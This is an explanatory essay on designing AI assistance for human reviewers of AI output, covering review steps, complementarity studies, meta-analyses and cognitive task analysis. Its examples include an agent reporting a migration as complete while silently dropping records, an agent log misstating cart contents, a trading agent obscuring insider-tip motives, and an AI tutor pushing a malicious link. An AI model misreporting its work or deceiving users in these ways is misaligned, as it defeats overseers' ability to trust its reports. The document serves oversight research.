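# Designing AI assistance around where human overseers actually fail

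## What a human reviewer of AI output does, and two ways to help

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. An overseer, or reviewer, is someone who checks an AI system's output or actions and then accepts, corrects or rejects them.

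### Why developers rely on human review

Much of this reviewing happens before the public sees a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare a model's answers and pick the better one, and training pushes the model towards answers of that kind. People also help evaluate finished models and audit them for dangerous behaviour. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgement is critical at every stage, and that researchers have hardly examined how good that judgement is. Mistakes during training are especially harmful because the model learns from them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, warn that inconsistent supervision rewards behaviour that merely looks good. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that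 human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that are hard to supervise.

After release, the reviewer's job changes. AI agents, which use software tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks, often pause for a person's approval before doing something consequential, but they now act too often for anyone to approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is, and covering the actions in between with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they oversee agents. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work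 with it, watched it run and reviewed the result, settling for oversight that was efficient rather than perfect.

European law also relies on reviewers. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a person must be able to override a high-risk AI system, and under Article 26 the organisation using the system must give that job to competent, trained staff with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027 or later. The Act contains few technical specifications for oversight, according to a legal talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), so the design falls mainly to the system's developer.

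All of this assumes that the reviewer can tell good work from bad, which becomes less likely as AI systems take on work that their reviewers could not do themselves. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people supervise AI whose work they could not reliably or affordably check alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes the idea as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably. Some researchers prefer the term "amplified oversight" because, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity*, "scalable" can also mean getting through a large number of outputs.

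Most such methods use a second AI, the assistant, which is separate from the AI under review, to help the reviewer. How the assistant should help depends on what goes wrong in a review.

### Five steps, and one error that can slip through at each

A review has roughly five steps. The reviewer notices that something needs checking, works out what the AI did and what the task required, gathers evidence on whether the two match, judges the result, and acts on that judgement. Reviewers move back and forth between these steps, and the boundaries between them are a little arbitrary.

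The division resembles an older one from automation research. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a model for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It has four classes of function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Understanding the work belongs under analysis, judging under decision selection, and acting under implementation. Noticing and gathering evidence both belong under acquisition, but they are separated here because a reviewer who never looked needs different help from one who looked but lacked evidence. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An assistant that takes over one step of a review may therefore change how the person performs the others.

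In an invented but fairly ordinary case, a company asks an AI agent to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent writes a script, runs it and reports success. But the script skipped 40 records without raising an error, because each held a date in an old format that it could not convert. The new database holds the other 9,960 records, all of them correct. A reviewer now has to decide whether to approve the migration. If they approve it, the company will delete the old database, including the 40 records that were never copied.

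*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of web-browsing agents, describes a similar case with lower stakes. A participant was using an agent to order pizza and side dishes. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

The reviewer might approve the migration without really looking at the report. Dozens of such reports arrive each day, nearly all of them fine, and this one resembles the rest. AISI raises the worry that human auditors find it hard to sustain attention when almost everything they review is acceptable.

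The reviewer may instead open the script and be unable to follow it. They see the instruction to skip unreadable dates, but because they don't know the codebase, it looks like routine error handling. AISI expects this to be common when people audit AI research work, because auditors will often be unfamiliar with the code.

A reviewer who knows that migrations can lose records may still be unable to check whether this one did. If they can see only the agent's log and the new database, every record they open may be correct, because the missing ones aren't there to open. Even with access to the old database, looking up a random sample of 50 old records in the new one would reveal a missing customer only about 18% of the time. Comparing the row counts of the two databases would reveal the gap immediately. Passing tests don't rule out missing records if no test counts rows, but some of the developers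 Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took test results as a guarantee that code was correct.

A reviewer who has both counts can still misjudge them. Migrations often remove duplicate entries, so a shortfall of 40 could be harmless, and the agent's description of its procedure sounds sensible. When participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by citing the agent's "reasonable" process. Another reviewer might suspect that entries were lost but drop the suspicion after reading the agent's confident report of success.

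A reviewer can also reach the right conclusion but be unable to act on it. The approval screen may offer no way to stop the deletion, or the deletion may already have run. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to let a person influence the system. They argue that an effective overseer needs causal power (the ability to make a real difference), sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes the ability to stay attentive during a dull task) and the right intentions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a required approval also provides no oversight when people give it out of habit.

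In all of these versions, the company's records show one approved migration and 40 missing customers. Counting such errors shows how often reviewers fail, but not at which step. Finding the bottleneck, the step where help would most reduce a reviewer's errors, takes a separate investigation.

### A second judgement, or help with the failing step

An assistant can do the whole review and give the reviewer its own verdict on whether the output is right, safe or good. For the migration, it would read the request, the script and the log, and return "complete" or "incomplete", probably with reasons. Alternatively, an assistant can do only the step where the reviewer fails and leave the verdict to the person. The work this involves varies a good deal with the step.

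| Where the reviewer of the migration fails | Help aimed at that step |
|---|---|
| Noticing | A flag on this report, because an irreversible deletion follows |
| Understanding | A plain account of what the script does with a record it cannot convert |
| Gathering evidence | Row counts from both databases, and a list of customers found only in the old one |
| Judging | A request to explain the gap of 40 before seeing the agent's own explanation |
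| Acting | A hold on the deletion that only the reviewer can release |

The two kinds of help become harder to distinguish at the judging step. If the reviewer has all the evidence but cannot find the flaw, useful help has to point towards it, and a specific enough hint effectively gives the reviewer a verdict.

Researchers at Google DeepMind were already working on this choice in 2024. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on their rater-assistance research, Bridgers (2024) listed several ways to show people an AI fact-checker's findings: with or without its verdict, with all the search results or only the cited evidence, or as a debate between possible verdicts. Bridgers said some of these might be more helpful but also more leading. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation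 might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having a person there.

In its agenda, AISI starts from the human side. It assumes that the model has more expertise than the people rating it, and that these raters can call on other AI systems weaker than the model. It then asks how best to use those systems, and whether people tend to ignore their help or follow it uncritically. Voudouris and colleagues, several of them at AISI, name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification that exceeds the reviewer's expertise. Most of these correspond to a step of the review, but contested values do not, because when people disagree about what a good output would be, a reviewer can complete every step properly and still have no agreed answer.

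A second judgement has strong practical advantages. It is general, because one capable model can assess both a database migration and a medical summary. It is also cheap to build. The fact-checking model of Jain and colleagues, for example, could serve both as a rater and as an assistant to human raters. Scoring is easy too, because a developer can compare the assistant's verdicts with independently established correct answers, without recruiting human participants. According to *Sampura Research Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment* (2026), the launch post of a nonprofit founded by former DeepMind researchers, most work on scalable oversight uses language models in place of human judges, partly because this makes experiments cheaper and faster, and partly because many researchers expect people to play a shrinking role anyway.

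A verdict on the whole output can also catch an error no matter which step the reviewer would have missed it at, so nobody has to know in advance where the reviewer is weak. This kind of general help has worked at least once. In Anthropic's 2022 paper *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who simply chatted with an unreliable language model did substantially better on the test tasks than the model alone, and better than they did unaided.

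Targeted help starts with studying real reviewers doing the real task to find where they fail, and the findings may not apply to the next task. If the diagnosis is wrong, the help is nearly worthless. For example, row counts don't help a reviewer who never opens the report. Testing is also slower, because the only meaningful measure is whether people review better with the help. Its advantage is that the person still forms their own judgement, which can differ from the AI's when the AI is wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a version of this for software teams, in which automated monitoring directs scarce human attention to the cases that warrant it and a named person makes the final decision.

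Jain and colleagues cite a research review which found that a person and an AI together are more likely to outperform either alone when the AI completes subtasks than when it does the entire task. This is some general evidence for targeted help, but it doesn't establish the case, because an assistant could easily take over a subtask the reviewer was doing well instead of one they were failing at.

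### Relying too much and too little

Either kind of help can fail if reviewers rely on it too much or too little. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and the reviewer alone would have done better. For example, a reviewer who had spotted the gap of 40 might approve the migration anyway because the assistant passed it as complete. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right, such as when the assistant correctly reports missing records and the reviewer dismisses the report as another false alarm.

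Both terms describe outcomes. Automation bias, the psychological tendency to accept a machine's output without enough attention to contrary evidence, contributes to over-reliance. In a definition that Sterz and colleagues quote, the output becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". By that definition, a verdict can displace the earlier steps of the review, including ones that the reviewer would have done well. But not all over-reliance comes from bias. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, reconstructing what a change to the code should do and running the relevant tests takes far more work than clicking approve, so a busy reviewer who accepts the output may be acting reasonably.

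An assistant also gives the reviewer a second AI system to rely on. The reviewer of the migration might trust the agent's report of success too readily. An assistant could correct that, but the reviewer might then trust the assistant just as readily. Bridgers warned that average results can hide this problem, because raters may be more accurate overall with an assistant but do worse than they would have done alone on the items where the assistant is wrong.

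## Measuring whether help corrects the reviewer's errors

A reviewer who repeated an AI judge's answers would score as well as the AI but never correct its mistakes. Another reviewer might have the same average accuracy but be right on different cases, including many that the AI gets wrong. Only the second reviewer is useful as a check on the AI, so a test of an assistant has to measure separately what reviewers do when the AI is wrong.

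Shi and colleagues based their measurements on complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In their study, the AI is a judge that answers the same question as the human reviewer, such as whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. In the database migration, both would say whether the job was complete.

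### Opportunity, risk and the ceiling

Each item has four possible outcomes, since the person and the AI can each be right or wrong. Shi and colleagues name the two in which they differ:

- Opportunity: Ω = P(person right, AI wrong)
- Risk: R = P(person wrong, AI right)

The names make sense if the AI's answer is the default. Switching to the person's answer corrects an error on an Ω item and introduces one on an R item. A perfect router, or oracle, would pick a right answer whenever either of them had one, and its accuracy is the ceiling for any method that chooses between the two:

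- Oracle ceiling = P(AI right) + Ω

The ceiling also equals P(person right) + R, so routing can improve on the better of the two by at most the smaller of Ω and R.

In the study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of items. Unaided reviewers, scored by the most common answer among three reviewers per item, were right on 62.5%. The reviewers were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items (Ω), and Sonnet was right and the reviewers wrong on 15.5% (R). The ceiling on their combined accuracy is therefore 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

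That gap is large, but it would have been larger if the errors had been independent. Ω would then have been 62.5% of the 34.7% that Sonnet got wrong, or about 21.7%. Items that are hard for a model tend to be hard for people too. A second model's errors overlap with Sonnet's even more. On the items held out for testing, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have reached 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for a perfect choice between Sonnet and the human reviewers.

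Two further quantities show what an assistant does to a reviewer:

- Correction rate: q0 = P(person right, given that the AI is wrong)
- Accuracy when the AI is right: q1 = P(person right, given that the AI is right)

Average accuracy weights q0 by how often the AI is wrong and q1 by how often it is right. Sonnet is wrong on about a third of items, so a gain of just over one point in q1 offsets a two-point loss in q0.

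### What two assistants did to the correction rate

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets covering deception by AI models, unsafe robot plans, preferences between chatbot replies, cultural knowledge, facts that need a web search, reasoning puzzles, and questions on when law or medicine calls for treating groups differently. The researchers looked at more than forty benchmarks and kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. This excluded several tests of AI monitoring, on which models already scored about 95%. The 12.7% was therefore measured on tasks chosen to leave room for human corrections, and Ω would be smaller on easier work.

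Raters worked unaided or with one of two assistants. The first, Top-N, used Sonnet to propose three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The interface showed them in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence, to discourage raters from simply choosing the answer it rated most likely. The second, iterative subtask delegation, used Gemini to split the question into subtasks, fill in those it had high confidence in, leave the others to the rater and then combine the answers. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions the rater had no blanks to fill.

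With the three candidates, the correction rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while accuracy on the items Sonnet had answered correctly rose by 7.3 points. The table shows the effect across all items.

| Share of all items | Unaided | With three candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only the AI right (R) | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Only the reviewer right (Ω) | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |
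| Reviewer accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Oracle ceiling | 78.0% | 72.4% |

Average accuracy changed by less than a point, but reviewers' corrections fell by more than two-fifths, and the ceiling dropped to about 72%. Subtask delegation is more troubling because average accuracy rose, from 62.5% to 64.5%, and a developer looking only at that figure would probably adopt the tool. But the correction rate measured against Gemini fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, which lowers the ceiling from 76.6% to roughly 71%.

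In practice, such a loss could mean approving dangerous robot plans. Reviewers judged unsafe detailed plans correctly 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with the three candidates, and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on the safe plans rose, so assisted reviewers had become more willing to approve plans, whether safe or unsafe.

Offering alternatives did little to protect raters when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong. In those cases, when another candidate on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked it only 11% of the time on one deception dataset and 16% of the time on the chatbot replies. In one item, a trading agent had bought shares after insider tips and then mentioned the tips in a report to its manager. The dataset labels the report as not deceptive because it discloses the tips, and three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's candidate answers to whether the report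 was deceptive included "yes", because the agent was trying to obscure its reasons, and "no", because of partial disclosure. All three assisted raters answered "yes", though they were less confident on average than the unaided raters who answered correctly.

Raters sometimes lost a correction without following the model's conclusion. One factual question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year had a given relation to those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the interface showed only its subtasks. Three raters each started from a different pre-filled fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

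Results also varied widely between tasks. Both assistants raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the questions about treating groups differently, where unaided raters had done badly. The three candidates lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on the facts that needed a web search. An average over such results is a poor predictor of how either assistant would affect accuracy on the next task.

### Why choosing between the two answers recovered so little

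An assistant that leads reviewers to make fewer corrections might be tolerable if a router could find the corrections that remain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence signal, a way of rescaling that signal, and a pairing of model and reviewers. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each configuration after seeing the test results, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. This comparison is demanding because it assumes someone already knows which of them is better on each dataset. Compared with Sonnet alone, the simplest rule raised accuracy over all the test items from 67.0% to 67.9%, with a ceiling of 79.1%.

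The reason lies in the confidence scores. A router gains only if it picks more Ω items than R items, so confidence has to be lower on the AI's wrong answers than on its right ones. When a right answer and a wrong answer are drawn at random, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher on the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, compared with 50% by chance. Rescaling can make stated confidence match average accuracy without making it any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five on 39 items that the reviewers had right, so a router based on agreement between answers kept Sonnet's answer every time.

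Shi and colleagues also tried reading confidence from the internal activity of a smaller open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, but these methods brought no consistent gain either. In another attempt, they gave a language model written rules about which questions suit people and which suit AI, taken from patterns in an earlier study. The rules did not carry over to the new tasks, so a developer who knows where people outperform a model on one task evidently can't infer much about the next. Confidence-based routing has worked elsewhere, in the fact-checking experiments of Jain and colleagues.

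### How far to trust the comparison

The assisted and unaided judgements came from separate rounds of recruitment, and the records do not show that people were randomly assigned to them. The differences are therefore observational. For the robot plans, 11 people gave all the unaided answers and 43 gave the answers with subtasks, so a few unusually careful or careless raters could affect the comparison. Each assistant also ran on only one model (Sonnet or Gemini), so nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

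On two datasets, the factual and the cultural questions, the benchmarked models could search the web but the assistants could not, so raters received worse advice than the benchmark scores suggest. This may explain much of the 26-point drop on the factual questions, but the lack of search cannot explain the whole fall in corrections. Unaided reviewers corrected about 500 of Sonnet's errors across the suite, and reviewers with three candidates corrected about 280. Going by the study's figures for each dataset, only around 160 of the 500 were in the two affected datasets. Even if assisted reviewers had corrected nothing there, they would have made more than 50 fewer corrections than unaided reviewers on the other datasets.

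Some of the reference answers are also doubtful. In the chatbot-reply dataset, the correct answer is whichever reply the original user preferred, but raters didn't see the earlier conversation. The researchers also found two errors in their own data handling. Older ratings had enlarged the unaided groups on the factual questions to about seven people per item, and larger groups vote more accurately. A strict text parser had discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers on the cultural questions but almost none of those given with subtasks. Both errors distorted the apparent effect of assistance, and the researchers fixed them before publishing. They suggest that a small difference between conditions could easily be an artefact. A 16-point fall in the correction rate is harder to explain that way, but a randomised replication would still be useful.

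### The earlier study behind the two assistants

Both assistants are adapted from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The study used 1,886 items from nine sources, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the AI and 420 raters supplying the unaided answers. The gap in skill was much wider here. On the 952 test items used for routing, the model scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. The opportunity was correspondingly small, at 8.9% of items, and the best routing scored 69.3%. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain of that size, so the extra 0.4 points is little evidence that routing helped.

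Xu and colleagues tested assistance on 122 items where the model was least confident. Showing raters the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came on the 46 items the model had right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the items the model had wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which is compatible with no effect.

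The correction rate did not fall in this study, although it later fell in Shi and colleagues' study. The difference may come from the choice of items. When raters correct only 19% of the model's errors, that rate has little room to fall, and when a model's confidence is low, its second answer has a reasonable chance of being right. Even so, when the model's main answer was wrong, raters followed one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and they did slightly worse when they followed a suggestion than when they refused.

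Subtask delegation failed for a different reason. It helped with long reading passages, where accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but scored zero on all 17 items about deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The model split the transcript into ten subtasks on weeds, groundcover and cats, and none involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The version Shi and colleagues tested therefore made the model state the overall objective and explain how each subtask related to it.

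### What a wider set of experiments found

These two studies come from overlapping teams and share much of their method. Broader evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It distinguishes augmentation, where the person with the AI outperforms the person alone, from synergy (also called complementarity), where the pair outperforms whichever of the two is better alone.

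Across the experiments, people with AI did better on average than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which is clear augmentation. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI, which is negative synergy. An assistant can therefore help its user a great deal while the pair still does worse than the AI alone. A trial that compares only assisted and unassisted reviewers cannot show this.

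The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, this is a problem for scalable oversight, which is meant to help reviewers with work they do badly.

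Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find, read and code the papers. By late October it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Augmentation was 0.53. Synergy was −0.35 in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, so better models have evidently not eliminated the problem.

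One result in the update is relevant to targeted help. Augmentation and synergy were both higher where the person and the AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain was indistinguishable from zero. The newer result is based on more data, but it is exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

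Feedback may also matter. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in a single session and never told them which they had got right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When the AI explained its answers, synergy was −0.31 without feedback and about +0.3 with it, although the second estimate's uncertainty range includes zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the link is a correlation. One-session experiments still call for caution, because reviewers who learned where an assistant goes wrong might keep more of their corrections.

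### Finding information the reviewer has not used

The correction rate shows that an assistant is failing without showing what would have helped. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, offer a way to estimate that from past decisions. They compare two hypothetical payoffs. One is the best that an ideal decision-maker could expect from knowing only the person's decisions, D. The other is the best it could expect from knowing D and some further piece of information, V:

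- Unused value of V = best expected payoff from D and V − best expected payoff from D alone

The idea is that information a person already uses will show up in their decisions. For the migration, D would be reviewers' past approvals and rejections, and V the difference in row counts. An analyst would train one model to predict lost records from the decisions alone and another from the decisions plus the difference in row counts. If the second model led to much better choices, reviewers were not using the difference, and displaying it might help. If the two models did equally well, either the difference carried no useful information or reviewers were already using it.

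Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people who guessed house prices alone and then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers built two AIs of nearly equal accuracy. The first used only four features that participants could understand. The second also used two features whose names and scales the researchers had disguised, so its predictions contained about 1.8 times as much information that people's guesses lacked. The second AI reduced people's error by 6.24 percentage points and the first by 5.96, a small difference, and the margins of error touched. When the explanation highlighted the features that carried the unused information, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points, a wider gap that the AIs' accuracy would not have predicted. However, the researchers had ensured in advance that one AI had information people lacked, which isn't guaranteed with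 a real assistant.

People can fail to use information that is available to them. In a reanalysis of a deepfake-detection experiment, Guo and colleagues found that an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information in the task, while people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%. The analysis also found that people underused a useful clue, a flickering face, which makes it a candidate for targeted help.

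The measure needs ground truth and many past decisions, and it gives an upper limit. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier statement of the approach, acknowledges that the measure describes the improvement an ideal decision-maker could achieve. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the idea by training a language model to point out signals in text that the decision-maker has not used.

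### When copying an assistant pays

Simple arithmetic shows why copying makes errors overlap. Suppose a reviewer copies the AI judge on a random share c of items and relies on their own judgement for the rest. Then:

- New correction rate = (1 − c) × q0
- New accuracy when the AI is right = (1 − c) × q1 + c

Ω and R both shrink by a factor of 1 − c, while the reviewer's average accuracy moves towards the AI's. If the two were about equally accurate at first, as Sonnet and the unaided reviewers were, the average hardly changes no matter how much the reviewer copies.

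This crude model comes fairly close to what Shi and colleagues observed. If raters copied on 44% of items, corrections would fall by as much as they did with the three candidates, and copying on 40% would produce the fall seen with subtasks. At those rates, the model predicts about 87% accuracy on items the AI had right, compared with observed figures of about 84% and 89%. A persuasive rationale would have much the same effect as blind copying, so this pattern doesn't show that raters copied blindly.

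Copying the assistant helps most clearly when the reviewer is far weaker than the assistant. On the questions about treating groups differently, unaided reviewers scored 37.9% on the test items and Sonnet scored 84.5%. With Sonnet's candidates, reviewers scored 69.0%. That is a large improvement if a person has to make the decision, but it is still well below Sonnet alone. The argument for replacing the reviewer starts from that gap.

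Selective copying can produce higher accuracy than either the person or the AI achieves alone. Random copying always gives an accuracy between the two, and the 69% on hotel reviews falls in that range. The 90% on birds exceeds both, so those participants must have followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

A reviewer can weigh the assistant's advice and still rely on it too much. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent evidence when it partly rests on facts the person already has. A doctor might count a test result twice, once directly and once through the AI's diagnosis. In the model, the benefit of assistance is the value of what the AI adds to the person's own information, minus a penalty for this double counting. When the overlap is small, even a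 person who double counts gains from the advice. At moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a stronger one helps. At high overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

Copying the assistant can also raise the correction rate, provided that the assistant makes different mistakes from the AI being checked and is right on more of that AI's errors than the reviewer is. A second language model may not meet this condition. On the test items in Shi and colleagues' study, Gemini was right on about 24% of Sonnet's errors and unaided reviewers on about 37%, so reviewers who copied Gemini would have corrected Sonnet less often. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people and language models make positively correlated errors in forecasting, and that prompting the models to reason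 as contrarians or consider other information did not reliably change this.

The information the assistant checks probably matters more. In the migration, an assistant that read only the agent's log would miss the same 40 customers the agent missed, and a reviewer who copied it would gain nothing. If the assistant counted the rows in both databases instead, its mistakes would be mostly unrelated to the agent's, and a reviewer who knew nothing about databases would benefit from copying it.

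## Finding where reviewers fail with cognitive task analysis

A developer can find a reviewer's bottleneck using cognitive task analysis, a set of interview and observation methods for learning what people look at, how they interpret it and where they go wrong.

### Where the methods came from

Older forms of task analysis list the visible actions in a job. This suits procedures but misses most of what matters in a job made up of judgements. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes how this became a problem for the US Navy. Machines had taken over the predictable work and left people with inference, diagnosis and decisions, while course designers' methods still dealt mainly with behaviour. An AI agent that does the work and leaves a person to approve it takes the same shift further.

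Many of the newer methods grew out of naturalistic decision making, a research movement that studies how experienced people make decisions in real settings such as fires and hospital wards. Its researchers mostly wanted to capture expertise in order to teach or support it. Someone studying AI review also wants to understand failures, and so has to compare people who catch errors with people who miss them. This is feasible for database migrations, because some engineers are good at spotting lost records. But scalable oversight is ultimately meant for work that nobody can review well, where the comparison is much harder because there is no expert to interview.

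### Reconstructing a real case

The critical decision method, which Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor published in 1989, starts from one real incident in which a person's judgement mattered. The interviewer goes over the incident with the person several times. The person first tells the story without interruption. Together they then put the events on a timeline and mark each point where the person made a decision or changed their view of the situation. At each point the interviewer asks what the person noticed, what they expected to happen, what they were trying to achieve and what else they considered doing. Finally, the interviewer asks what the person would have done if a certain cue had been absent, or what a beginner would have done.

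In the migration example, the interviewer might ask an engineer about the last time they nearly approved a faulty migration. The engineer may first say that something felt wrong, which doesn't help a designer. Further questions might reveal that the job finished slightly too fast, or that the engineer never allows a deletion without comparing counts first. The interview produces an annotated timeline of cues, expectations and decisions.

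*The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026), a retrospective on more than 30 years of this work, describes a project at a children's hospital. The team collected accounts of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and listed the cues that clinicians used, including those for judging blood flow to the hands and feet. The team then turned the incidents into simulator scenarios for training paediatricians. Militello reports that the training improved both the recognition of sepsis and patient outcomes. This is good evidence that such interviews can find something worth fixing, though the fix here was training rather than software.

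### A shorter version for practitioners

Interviewers need long practice to use the critical decision method well. *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*, a 1998 paper by Militello and Hutton, presents a streamlined alternative for designers who have little time and no background in cognitive psychology. It consists of three interviews:

- In the task diagram interview, an expert divides the task into three to six steps and says which of them take mental skill. The limit on steps keeps the conversation from sinking into detail.
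- In the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for real examples of particular kinds of expertise, such as recognising an anomaly, predicting what will happen next, using a trick of the trade or compensating for faulty equipment. For each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and what a less experienced person might have got wrong.
- In the simulation interview, the expert works through a challenging scenario and explains, for each major event, what they think is going on, what they would do and which mistakes a novice would be likely to make.

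The analyst then combines the answers in a cognitive demands table. Each row lists one difficult judgement, why it is difficult, the common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use to avoid them.

Militello and colleagues tested applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA) with graduate students, who learned it in workshops and used it to interview experts in firefighting command and naval electronic warfare. The students consistently drew out knowledge that comes from experience and wrote accurate training materials from it. The test did not cover tool design, and although the researchers thought ACTA could also inform interface design, they left this to later research.

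### Thinking aloud

A think-aloud study relies less on memory than an interview about a past case, because people say whatever comes to mind while they do the task. A researcher then codes the transcript. Two reviewers of the migration might both click approve, but for different reasons. One might find the right line, the one about unreadable dates, but misunderstand it and remark that it's just error handling. The other might never mention the old database and spend five minutes opening customer records in the new one, which cannot contain the evidence.

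Critics of the think-aloud method worry that talking changes how people think. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, using an arithmetic game in which players combine four numbers to make 24. They assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to play without that instruction. The think-aloud group took 125 seconds per problem, against 118 for the other group, and solved 49% of the problems, against 53%. The difference in solve rates fell just short of statistical significance. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking slowed people down without changing their approach. They also cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour.

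The other objection used to be the cost of coding the recordings, which language models have largely removed. In the study by Wurgaft and colleagues, two researchers took just over eight hours each, on average, to code 50 recordings by hand. At that pace, coding all 4,947 usable recordings would have taken 816 hours. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74, although it agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other. A harder problem is that people fall silent. The study discarded 1,240 of its 6,400 recordings because the players had said nothing relevant, and reviewers reading unfamiliar code may well go quiet at the moments an analyst wants to hear about.

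Other methods fill some of these gaps. The handbook *Protocols for CTA* also covers document analysis, walkthroughs of a recent case and workplace observation.

### Turning interviews into requirements for a tool

Decision-centred design is a framework for turning the task description in a cognitive demands table into an interface design. The design team picks out the hardest and most important decisions, states what a person needs to see or work out to make each one well, builds a prototype around those needs and tests it with its intended users. In one of Militello's projects, the team identified such needs through interviews about managing colorectal cancer screening. They designed an app around them, revised it over several rounds and then compared it with clinicians' existing electronic health record.

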